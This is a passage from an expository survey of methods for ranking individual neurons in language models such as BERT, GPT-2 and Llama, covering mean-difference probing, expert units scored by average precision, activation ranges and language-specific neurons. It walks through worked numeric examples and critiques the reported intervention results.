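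A classifier can reach high accuracy even with random neurons. When Fan and colleagues repeated this kind of test on parts of speech in BERT, a linear classifier reached 96% with the top 100 neurons from Probeless and 92% with 100 neurons picked at random. With 30 neurons, the figures were 92% and 81%. Accuracy is a more useful test with fewer neurons, but it still cannot show that the model uses those neurons.

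### Shifting neurons instead of removing them

Pitfall II is mistaking information the model encodes for information it uses. To test whether the model uses the information, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and ran the remaining layers, without a probe.

They first tried ablation, which sets neurons to zero. In most configurations, they could ablate about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the error rate. The choice of ranking made little difference, and in some configurations the reversed ranking worked better. After they removed 600 to 700 neurons, the model made many errors, but most of its answers were meaningless punctuation.

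Their other method, which they call translation, shifts the activations towards a different label. To turn a present-tense word into a past-tense one, they move each selected neuron in the direction of its past-tense average:

$$h_n \leftarrow h_n + \alpha_n\,\big(q_n(z') - q_n(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the word's own label and $z'$ is the new one. The coefficient $\alpha_n$ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the last. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12, because smaller values changed few words in the intended way and larger ones did more unrelated damage. If neuron A from the earlier example ranked first, the intervention would raise its activation on a present-tense word from about 0.2 to 5.8, far above its past-tense average of 0.9.

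To tell the intended changes from damage, they counted how often the model kept the right word but gave it the wrong form. They call this "correct lemma, wrong value", where the lemma is a word's dictionary form. If the model should output "makes", a shift in tense that produces "made" counts. "Make" does not count, and neither does "prepared", which has the wrong lemma. The rate is a share of all predictions, not just of the errors. Antverg and Belinkov's *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier workshop version of the study, gives the examples of "using" becoming "used" and "think" becoming "thought". The count relies on software that analyses each output word, so they ran these tests only in English, Spanish and French.

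The two methods gave very different results on Spanish gender in layer 2, with the same 50 neurons from Probeless:

| | Correct lemma, wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Setting them to zero | 0% | 1% |
| Shifting them | 37% | 49% |

About three-quarters of the errors from shifting were of the intended kind. Ablation alone would have given Antverg and Belinkov no reason to think the model used these neurons for gender. Other neurons may compensate for the ones set to zero, whereas shifting adds evidence for the wrong gender, which the other neurons have to outweigh.

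BERT learned to predict hidden words, but Antverg and Belinkov hid none in their test, so the right answer was already in the input. Their results show which neurons carry a visible word's tense or gender through to the output, but not that the model uses the same neurons to choose the form of another word. Layer 12 is the last layer, so the shift there acts directly on the part of the model that picks the output word.

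*IDANI* (2022) later used the same kind of shift to help a model trained on one kind of text process another. The method moves the top-ranked neurons' activations towards their averages on the kind of text the model was trained on. It doesn't need any labels for the new text.

### Which ranking changed the output most

For each ranking, Antverg and Belinkov shifted more and more neurons until the rate of intended errors levelled off. These are the rates in M-BERT at that point, as percentages for layers 2, 7 and 12:

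| | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4, 9, 11 | 2, 7, 4 | 6, 11, 17 |
| English tense | 39, 37, 51 | 26, 34, 41 | 38, 34, 46 |
| Spanish number | 28, 26, 23 | 19, 20, 16 | 35, 25, 40 |
| Spanish tense | 20, 16, 31 | 15, 11, 18 | 27, 20, 33 |
| Spanish gender | 29, 29, 26 | 25, 31, 16 | 37, 33, 35 |
| French number | 19, 18, 7 | 9, 17, 11 | 25, 20, 33 |
| French tense | 10, 10, 14 | 1, 6, 7 | 13, 8, 15 |
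| French gender | 17, 16, 14 | 17, 16, 6 | 22, 17, 20 |

Gaussian was the best ranking for small sets in the probing tests, but it is mostly the worst here. Probeless had a higher rate than Linear in 19 of the 24 cases and needed fewer neurons in 20 of them. The largest difference is for French number in layer 12, where shifting Probeless's neurons produced the intended error 33% of the time and shifting Linear's produced it 7% of the time.

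Linear does better on English tense in all three layers, although it needs 50 to 60 neurons and Probeless needs 30. Linear is also slightly ahead on Spanish number and French tense in layer 7. Some attributes were hard to change with any ranking. English number, for example, changed at most 17% of the time.

Antverg and Belinkov repeated the test on XLM-R and on three models trained on a single language each, one for English, one for Spanish and one for French. Comparing Probeless with Linear in the same 24 cases gives these totals:

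| | Probeless higher | Linear higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The lead nearly disappears in XLM-R, where Antverg and Belinkov describe the two rankings as roughly equal. To decide between them, they ran the single-language models and found Probeless better in most cases. But Linear did better on English tense in every layer of all three sets of models, and on French tense in every layer of the French model. The 24 cases are also not fully independent, since each attribute appears three times, once for each layer of the same model.

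In M-BERT, however, shifting the neurons that Probeless selected caused noticeably more errors overall than shifting those selected by the other two rankings, and many of the extra errors were not of the intended kind. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses, including some used for other things.

### A test that may favour the mean difference

These results are problematic as evidence that Probeless finds the neurons a model uses, because translation moves each neuron by a multiple of its mean difference, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest mean differences. With a coefficient of 8, translation would move neuron A from the earlier example by 5.6 and neuron B by 16. If only one neuron may move, Probeless chooses B. Even if the model relied on both neurons equally, moving B would probably change more words because B moves further.

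The same holds for larger sets, because the coefficients get smaller further down the ranking and Probeless gives the largest ones to the neurons with the largest gaps. For an attribute with two labels, no other ranking can produce a larger total change in activations with the same number of neurons. This larger change could account for the higher rates of both intended and other errors. It might also help explain why Linear beat Gaussian, since Linear's top neurons usually overlap more with Probeless's.

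The study's controls do not settle the matter. Shifting the neurons at the bottom of each ranking had no effect on the output, but the neurons at the bottom of the Probeless ranking have almost no difference in mean activation, so the shift hardly changes them. The result would be the same whether or not the model used those neurons.

How far the activations are moved can't be the whole explanation, however. For English tense in XLM-R, shifting 60 of Probeless's neurons in layer 7 gave the intended error 9% of the time, while shifting 50 of Linear's gave it 34% of the time. In layer 12, both rankings levelled off at 50 neurons, with rates of 19% for Probeless and 35% for Linear. Because English tense has two labels, Probeless must have moved the activations at least as far in total as Linear did, yet it did worse. One possible cause is that XLM-R's few very large coordinates may take top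 places in the ranking without having much to do with tense. Antverg and Belinkov did not test this, and suggest that differences in how the models split words into tokens may explain XLM-R's lower rates in general.

One can also argue that the mean difference is the right thing to measure, and that it does well on the test for a good reason. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, from a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A difference in means finds the pattern rather than the filter that a linear probe finds.

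Probeless and Linear can rank the same neurons very differently. Suppose neuron 1 outputs noise, plus 1 if the word is in the past tense, and neuron 2 outputs only the same noise. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives the tense exactly, so a linear probe gives them weights of 1 and −1, and Linear ranks them equally. Their differences in mean activation are 1 and 0, so Probeless ranks neuron 1 first and neuron 2 last, which is correct if the aim is to find neurons that respond to tense.

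Some experiments on whole directions support using the mean difference. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looked for the direction that separates true statements from false ones in a language model's activations. The difference in means classified statements about as well as a trained linear probe did, and had a stronger causal effect on the model's outputs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* blended the two directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and results improved steadily as the blend moved from the filter towards the pattern. These results support the direction in which Antverg and Belinkov pushed activations, but because a direction involves every neuron in the layer, they provide little evidence about whether the neurons with the largest gaps matter most.

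In the example with two neurons, if the model's later layers subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, as the probe does, then the model uses neuron 2 to determine the tense. Translation would never detect this, because it moves each neuron by a multiple of its gap, which is zero for neuron 2. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total amount of movement, or replace each selected neuron's activation with its value from a matching sentence in the other tense. Replacement would also keep each activation within its normal range, whereas moving it by eight times the gap does not.

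## Ranking by how well a neuron sorts sentences: expert units

Probeless can rank a neuron with large, noisy activations above one that separates two labels cleanly. A score can avoid this by using only the order of the activations. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) treat each neuron as a ready-made detector for a concept. They sort sentences from the neuron's highest activation to its lowest and check whether those containing the concept come first. A neuron that does this well is an "expert unit" for the concept.

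The idea came partly from Network Dissection, but here the labels apply to whole sentences. Suau and colleagues keep only a neuron's highest activation in each sentence, rather than the average. They count every output of four linear layers in each transformer block as a neuron, or unit. Two of these layers are in the attention module and two are in the MLP block. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks with 11,520 such units each, or 414,720 in total.

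### Average precision

To score a sorted list, go down it and stop at each sentence that contains the concept. At each stop, work out what share of the sentences so far contain the concept. Average precision (AP) is the mean of these shares:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

Here $P$ is the number of concept sentences and $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th one. Suppose three of six sentences contain the concept, and a unit puts them at ranks 1, 2 and 4. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. Other orders give other scores:

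| Ranks of the three concept sentences | Other sentences | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 1, 2, 13 | 30 | 0.74 |

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the score. With equal numbers of past and present words, neuron A from the comparison of English tenses scores almost 1, and the noisier neuron B scores only a little above the 0.5 expected by chance. But like a gap divided by its spread, average precision can be high for a neuron whose activation changes too little to affect later layers. A unit whose activation falls when the concept is present gets a low score, as in the third row.

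The last row of the table shows how the score depends on the share of concept sentences. It uses the same unit as the second row but includes ten copies of each sentence without the concept, which moves the third concept sentence from rank 4 to rank 13. In a long list, a random order scores roughly the share of concept sentences, which is 0.5 if half contain the concept and 0.09 if 100 out of 1,100 do. Chance scores are higher in short lists. A random order of the six sentences averages 0.65, so 0.92 is less far above chance here than it would be in a long list with the same share.

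Suau and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 sentences of each kind, depending on how many they had. A score of 0.95 is therefore harder to reach for some concepts than for others, although all the units ranked for one concept are scored on the same sentences.

*Whispering Experts* (2024), by several of the same researchers, uses a score without this dependence, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen concept sentence activates the unit more than a randomly chosen other sentence does. The unit in the second row responds more to the concept sentence in eight of nine such comparisons, so it scores 0.89. Duplicating the other sentences changes neither this score nor the chance level, which is always 0.5.

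That 0.5 doesn't apply to average precision, though it's easy to carry it over by mistake. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) treats an average precision of 0.5 as the border between units positively and negatively associated with a concept. The paper used 400 concept sentences and 1,000 others, so chance was about 0.29.

They also tested how much the choice of sentences matters by drawing eight random samples and comparing the sets of units that passed a given threshold. The sets had an IoU of about 0.8, and using more than 300 concept sentences did little to improve it. Raising the number of other sentences from 1,000 to 2,000 made the sets less stable at high thresholds. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that a larger sample includes more sentences related to the concept, or activates more polysemantic neurons. Part of the reason may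 be that adding other sentences lowers a unit's average precision even if it responds as before, so fewer units pass a high threshold.

### Experts in the models of 2018 and 2019

Suau and colleagues took their sentences from OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences, each with one word labeled with its dictionary sense. They built 1,641 concepts of two kinds. For the 1,344 "sense" concepts, the concept sentences contain a word used in a particular sense, and the other sentences don't contain the word. For the 297 "homograph" concepts, both sets of sentences contain the same word but in different senses, such as "chair" for a seat and for a professorship.

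They tested ten models, all small by current standards. In RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, almost every sense concept had at least one unit with an average precision above 0.90. A concept typically had a median of 7 units above 0.95, out of the 221,184 they examined. The homograph scores varied much more. These are the numbers of concepts with at least one unit above a very strict threshold, 0.997 for senses and 0.985 for homographs:

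| Model | Parameters | Sense concepts (of 1,344) | Homograph concepts (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 14 | 17 |
| BERT-Large | 330 million | 101 | 17 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 197 | 15 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 202 | 10 |

With at least 100 sentences of each kind, luck can't plausibly explain scores this high. But a unit can score well on a sense concept just by detecting the word, because none of the other sentences contain it. Keeping only the highest activation makes this even easier, since a single token is enough. Suau and colleagues found more sense concepts in the early layers than in later ones, which would be expected if many of the experts were word detectors. The homograph concepts rule out this shortcut, and far fewer of them had a near-perfect unit.

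Suau and colleagues also argued that models with more experts perform better. On average, the number of concepts a model had acquired explained about 83% of the variation in results on standard language tests. This is weak evidence, because the comparison involved at most five models and the researchers had picked the thresholds that gave the strongest correlation.

The overlap between rankings is better evidence that the experts are related to meaning. For each concept, Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units in RoBERTa-Large. The set for "chair" as a seat had an IoU of 0.46 with the set for "table" and 0.36 with the set for "bed". For "chair" as a professorship, the closest sets included "fellow" (0.37) and "director" (0.30). Two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.005.

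Fedzechkina and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of words and compared the overlap of each pair's expert sets with people's ratings of how similar the words are. In the largest Pythia model they tried (12 billion parameters), the correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.84 between human raters. The published version, *ExpertLens* (2026), reports that expert sets match human judgements significantly better than sparse autoencoder features do. A test like this can support a whole set of rankings without anyone inspecting the units, but a few wrong units near the top of one ranking would hardly change the result.

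### Forcing the experts on

Suau and colleagues also tested whether the experts influence what a model writes. They held the top-ranked units at the values typical of the concept, whatever the input was, while the model generated text. In one example, GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" as they forced more and more experts for "bird". With 40 units, the continuation mentioned treasures and a horse but no birds. With 60, it mentioned house sparrows, and with 80, ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". With 200 units, or 0.05% of the total, it degenerated into repetitions of the word "bird".

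The method could also tell two senses of a word apart. Experts for "lead" as an advantage in a race produced text about a competitor on a podium, and experts for the metal produced text about nickel, zinc and copper. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the method worked.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) followed up with *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, in which they forced experts for "woman" or "man" in GPT-2 Medium while it continued 1,037 openings about occupations, such as "The nurse said that". They counted how many units it took to make "she" and "he" equally likely. The median was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". Openings with a strong stereotype, such as those about nurses and warriors, needed more.

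The text also stayed fairly natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, was 69.5 for "woman" and 64.6 for "man". FUDGE, which trains a separate model to steer the output, had perplexities of 85.4 and 83.3 at the same balance.

To test the ranking, Suau and colleagues compared the top 30 units with each successive group of 30 and with ten random groups of 30. The top 30 had the largest effect, and the effect generally shrank further down the ranking. However, it rose again for ranks 121 to 150 in one test and 91 to 120 in the other, so some useful units were probably ranked too low. The comparison used only two openings, one for each gender.

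The random groups are a more demanding control here than the bottom-ranked neurons were for Probeless, because the shift hardly changed those neurons. Suau and colleagues calculated a unit's typical value from its highest activation in each sentence, then held the unit at that value for every token. This raises the activation of even a unit that has nothing to do with the concept. It also puts the network in an unusual state, because a unit that normally peaks on one word now stays at its peak throughout.

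Setting the experts to zero did not remove the concept from the text. The experiments therefore show that forcing these units on can be enough to introduce a concept, but not that the units are necessary for the model to write about it. *Whispering Experts* reduces activations in proportion to how well a unit detects toxic language, rather than setting them all to zero. A unit with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its activation, and one with 0.95 keeps a tenth.

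### Personality traits in Llama 3

Harada and Hamada (2026) used the same score in *Psychological Concept Neurons* to look for units that respond to each of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, 12 for each trait, and asked which trait each statement belonged to. The study therefore concerns how the model recognises traits, not what personality it has.

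A neuron here is a hidden unit of an MLP block, read at the last token of the input before the function $\sigma$ is applied. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 of these units each, 458,752 in total. The 1,000 units with the highest average precision for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The top 10% of units for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would. Some of that separation is automatic, because a unit that ranks the statements about extraversion first must rank the others lower.

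Harada and Hamada then tried to make the model mistake one trait for another. They set the top 30% of units for the target trait to the 99th percentile of their values on that trait's statements, which is practically the maximum when there are only 12. They also set the units for the correct trait to very low values. They measured the result with a linear probe that reads the trait from a layer's output, and with the trait name that the model generated:

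| Units changed | Measured by | How often the answer became the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of layer 16 (about 4,300) | Probe on that layer | More than 80% for some traits |
| Top 30% of the whole model (about 138,000) | Generated trait name | Up to about 50% |
| Top 30% of layer 16 | Generated trait name | Almost never |

Changing the units in layer 16 was therefore enough to change the probe's result there, but not the model's answer. The probe reads a layer's output just after the MLP block has added its contribution, so changing thousands of hidden units in that block is very likely to change the result. The model's answer also depends on the later layers, which can use copies of the information that the intervention did not change. Harada and Hamada likewise suggest that processing elsewhere in the model counteracts the change.

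Even the intervention on the whole model often made it answer extraversion when the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality. The study also uses "generation" to mean producing a single label, so the results show little about whether these units affect the personality expressed in longer texts.

The experiment is weak evidence for the ranking. A set with 30% of all units contains many that are far from expert, and Harada and Hamada did not compare it with a random 30%. They also used the same 60 statements to choose the units, set their values and measure the effect.

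### Comparing sentences in pairs

Sentences about the same concept can differ in length, topic and vocabulary, all of which affect a neuron's activation. Minimal pairs reduce this problem because the two sentences differ in only one thing, as in "The dogs chase Anna" and "The dogs chases Anna". In 2025, *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* used them to give every neuron in Qwen3 a "separability score", which measures how reliably it distinguishes the acceptable sentence from the unacceptable one. The pairs came from BLiMP, which covers English grammar, and COMPS, which covers the properties of everyday things. The method records each neuron's activation at the last token of both sentences, matches the two lists of activations pair by pair and computes a score based on correlation.

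Suppose a neuron outputs 5, 9 and 2 on three acceptable sentences and 4, 8 and 1 on their unacceptable partners. Comparing the sentences in each pair shows that its output is always higher on the acceptable one. But if we sort all six sentences by output, acceptable and unacceptable ones alternate, and the average precision is only 0.76.

The correlation between this neuron's two lists is exactly 1, the same as for a neuron that doesn't distinguish the sentences at all, because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation. The correlation between its activation and the label "acceptable" is weak, at 0.17. Neither correlation measures how consistently the neuron separates the pairs.

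The average score per layer peaked in early layers for word forms and syntax, and in the middle and later layers for conceptual knowledge and for phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. This pattern agrees with earlier findings, but the agreement is stronger support for the layer averages than for any particular neuron's score.

When only the last token is read, a neuron that separates two sentences may just be responding to their different last words, unless both end in the same word, in which case any difference must come from the words before it. BLiMP also generates its sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that they often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. A neuron may therefore separate the pairs from one template without responding to the grammatical rule in ordinary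 text.

One test for this is whether the same neurons respond to related rules. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) located the units most responsive to each of 67 syntactic phenomena in seven open models. They found that different types of agreement share units, which is harder to explain as a quirk of one template.

### Concepts in the middle of a neuron's range

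Average precision assumes that a neuron responds to a concept with its highest activations. Suppose instead that a neuron outputs about 1 on sports news, 5 on business news and 9 on technology news. With three articles on each topic, the business articles take ranks 4, 5 and 6, so the average precision for business is (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6)/3, or 0.38. With many articles on each topic, it falls to 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 expected from a random order. Yet selecting the articles with activations between 3 and 7 would pick out the business articles perfectly. Reversing the order doesn't help, because business stays in the middle.

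Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that concepts often occupy such ranges. They studied BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on texts labeled for topic, emotion or sentiment. They define a neuron as a coordinate of a layer's output, and most of their experiments use the second-to-last layer.

The paper first ranks the neurons for each concept by average absolute activation, and the top neurons for different concepts are often the same. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive and for negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. The paper takes this as evidence that even the most salient neurons are polysemantic. However, the ranking doesn't compare a concept with anything else, so a neuron with a large absolute activation on every input will rank near the top for every concept.

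Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activations for a single concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that different concepts often have different averages. They therefore assign each concept a range on each neuron, from 2.5 standard deviations below its average to 2.5 above, which covers about 99% of the concept's activations. If a neuron averages 5 on business news with a standard deviation of 0.8, its range for business news is 3 to 7.

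Llama neuron 1525 looks much like the made-up example. Texts near the average of its range for science and technology were about computer chips. Those near the upper end also involved business, such as subscription plans, and those near the lower end touched on world news and sport. Haider and colleagues had a language model summarise the texts, but they gave it the topic labels and told it which part of the range each text came from, so its descriptions are not an independent check.

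*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) supports the general idea with a different type of concept, language. It compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, and finds neurons whose activations on English are negative but distinct from their activations on other languages.

To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one concept without affecting the others. They either set the chosen neurons to zero on every input, or did so only when a neuron's activation fell within the range for the target concept. They chose 50% of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

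| | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
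| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Restricting the intervention to a range barely changed its effect on the target concept, and usually did less damage to other concepts. It also did less damage to Llama in general. With the neurons chosen for news topics, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when Haider and colleagues removed whole neurons, but only to 8.0 when they removed ranges.

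Much of this follows from how the ranges are defined. A range covers about 99% of the target concept's activations, so the two interventions are nearly identical on texts about the target. On other texts, zeroing only part of a neuron's range changes fewer activations than zeroing all of it. The results therefore show that the ranges are different enough to be useful for editing a model, but they don't show that later layers treat an activation of 5 as "business" and one of 9 as "technology".

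The ranges also overlap, far more in Llama than in BERT. Haider and colleagues measured how much the activations for every pair of concepts overlapped on each neuron. On the 14 encyclopedia topics, the overlap was below 25% in 86% of the comparisons in BERT, but in only 27% of those in Llama. On emotions, only 4% of Llama's comparisons had an overlap below 25%, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. This fits the intervention results, in which Llama still lost 59 points on the emotions they had meant to leave alone.

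## Ranking by how often a neuron fires: language-specific neurons

Average precision uses the order of a neuron's activations but not their size. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) used only whether each activation is above zero. They wanted to find neurons that a language model uses for one language, such as French, but not for others. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), measures how unevenly a neuron's firing is divided among languages.

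A neuron here is a hidden unit of an MLP block. In gated models, Tang and colleagues use only the gate value to decide whether a neuron fires, so a neuron with a gate value of 4 counts as firing whether its final activation is 7.9 or −7.9.

### From firing rates to a score

The method starts with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. For each neuron, $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it fires. Dividing each rate by the sum of all the rates gives shares that add up to 1, and the entropy of these shares is the score:

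$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and on 3% of English and Chinese tokens. The rates add up to 0.66, so the shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The entropy is 0.09 + 0.14 + 0.14, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). A neuron with equal rates in all three languages scores ln 3, or 1.10, which is the maximum. Lower scores mean more specific neurons:

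| | French | English | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires mostly on French | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Hardly ever fires | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.37 |
| Fires on two languages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Fires equally on all three | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

The second neuron has the same score as the first, although it fires on fewer than 1% of French tokens. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a second condition is needed because neurons that almost never fire can trivially get a low entropy. Tang and colleagues require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in the largest model they studied. They then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

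A selected neuron counts as specific to every language in which it passes the threshold. With seven languages the maximum score is 1.95, and a neuron that fires equally on two of them and never on the others scores only 0.69. "Language-specific" neurons can therefore belong to several languages, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes. That paper applies the same score to the features of sparse autoencoders.

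### What the score discards

LAPE doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in every language has maximum entropy, so LAPE rejects it, even if its average activation is 5 on French and 0.5 on the other languages. Ranking neurons by difference in mean activation would put it near the top for French.

The score also misses neurons that fire much less often on one language than on the others. With seven languages, a neuron that fires on 3% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in the other six scores 1.82, close to the maximum of 1.95, even though its low firing rate on English identifies the language very well.

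Ignoring activation strength prevents a few very large activations from dominating the score. When Tang and colleagues used average activations instead of firing rates, the neurons they selected were less specific. For example, removing those chosen for Indonesian also harmed the model's Spanish.

Counting positive activations works much worse outside the gate. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that gate activations are positive about a quarter of the time, at rates that vary between languages. The product of the two readings, which is what later layers receive, is positive about half the time in every language, so the entropies are all near the maximum. Selectivity here is the damage to the target language divided by the damage to the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing neurons by the product instead of the gate lowered LAPE's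 selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5.

The study's own method selects neurons whose activations for one language, or a small group of languages, barely overlap in distribution with those for the others. This makes the most difference for English. LAPE found 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but changing them did not measurably harm the model's English. Changing the English neurons that the distribution method found raised the model's loss (its error at predicting the next token) by 1.47 on English Wikipedia text. Across the models tested, 63% to 72% of these English neurons had a negative average activation on English, so a method that counts positive activations would not find them.

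### Removing one language at a time

Tang and colleagues mainly studied LLaMA-2, in three sizes, and BLOOM, both now old models. LAPE selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B. It selected 836 for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. These counts add up to about 34,500 because some neurons were selected for more than one language, with an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. Most of the selected neurons were in the first two and the last few layers.

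They suggested that English has so few because a model's dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Given the later results on negative activations, another possible explanation is that LAPE misses many English neurons.

To test the selection, they set one language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to everyday questions in six languages, on a scale from 1 to 10. With no neurons removed, the grades ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese. Removing neurons changed them by these amounts:

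| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
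| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |

The grade for each language was lowest when its own neurons were removed, whereas removing random neurons changed no grade by more than 0.26. But the grades for related languages often fell too. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade by 1.62 points and the Spanish grade by 1.50. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

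This is a strong check for a ranking that nobody can inspect, because it makes a separate prediction for each language and most of the ways it could fail would be obvious. It tests the selected neurons only as a group, however, and many members of the group may contribute little. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons, and the distribution method agreed on 989 of them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* changed the two parts separately and measured the average rise in loss:

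| LAPE's neurons | Number | Rise on their own language | Rise on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also chosen by the distribution method | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Chosen by LAPE alone | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

About a fifth of the neurons did most of the damage to their own language and almost none to the others.

The intervention in that study replaces a neuron's activation with its average on the other languages. This has the same problem as Antverg and Belinkov's translation test, because the selected neurons are also the ones that move furthest. As a control, the study moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. The same number of standard deviations can be a different distance for different neurons, but a gap this large is hard to explain by distance alone.

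### Keeping the lowest neurons as well

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, started from the average precision method of Suau and colleagues. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over a text, instead of taking the maximum, because they wanted neurons that respond throughout a text. For each language, they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, which tend to have unusually low activations on texts in that language.

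They then held these neurons at their median values for the target language while the model wrote text from scratch. This is how often the text came out in the target language, averaged over the six languages:

| | No change | Highest 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

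Forcing the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes worked much better than forcing the highest-ranked ones. For Chinese in BLOOM, forcing the lowest 1,000 produced Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 1% for the highest 1,000. The advantage of using both groups is harder to interpret because it also involves changing twice as many neurons.

The distribution study later found that English neurons with negative averages have more effect on switching out of English than those with positive averages, and less on switching into it. Changing the negative ones made Llama-3.1-8B switch from English to the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive ones and 1% for LAPE's neurons. For switching into English, the positive ones and LAPE's both worked at least 96% of the time, and the negative ones 71%.

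### Turning a language up

Raising the activations of a language's neurons can keep a model from answering in the wrong language. When Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B questions in Indonesian, it answered in Indonesian 40% of the time. After they raised the activations of its Indonesian neurons to their usual level, it did so 99% of the time. Several studies in 2025 examined the limits of this control and whether it also makes a model better at the language.

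Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each of 21 languages and tried to force the answer into another language. They compared replacing each target-language neuron's activation with its average on that language, adding the average to the existing activation, and adding only the difference between that average and the average on the other languages. With the 5% of neurons that had the lowest LAPE scores, the success rates were:

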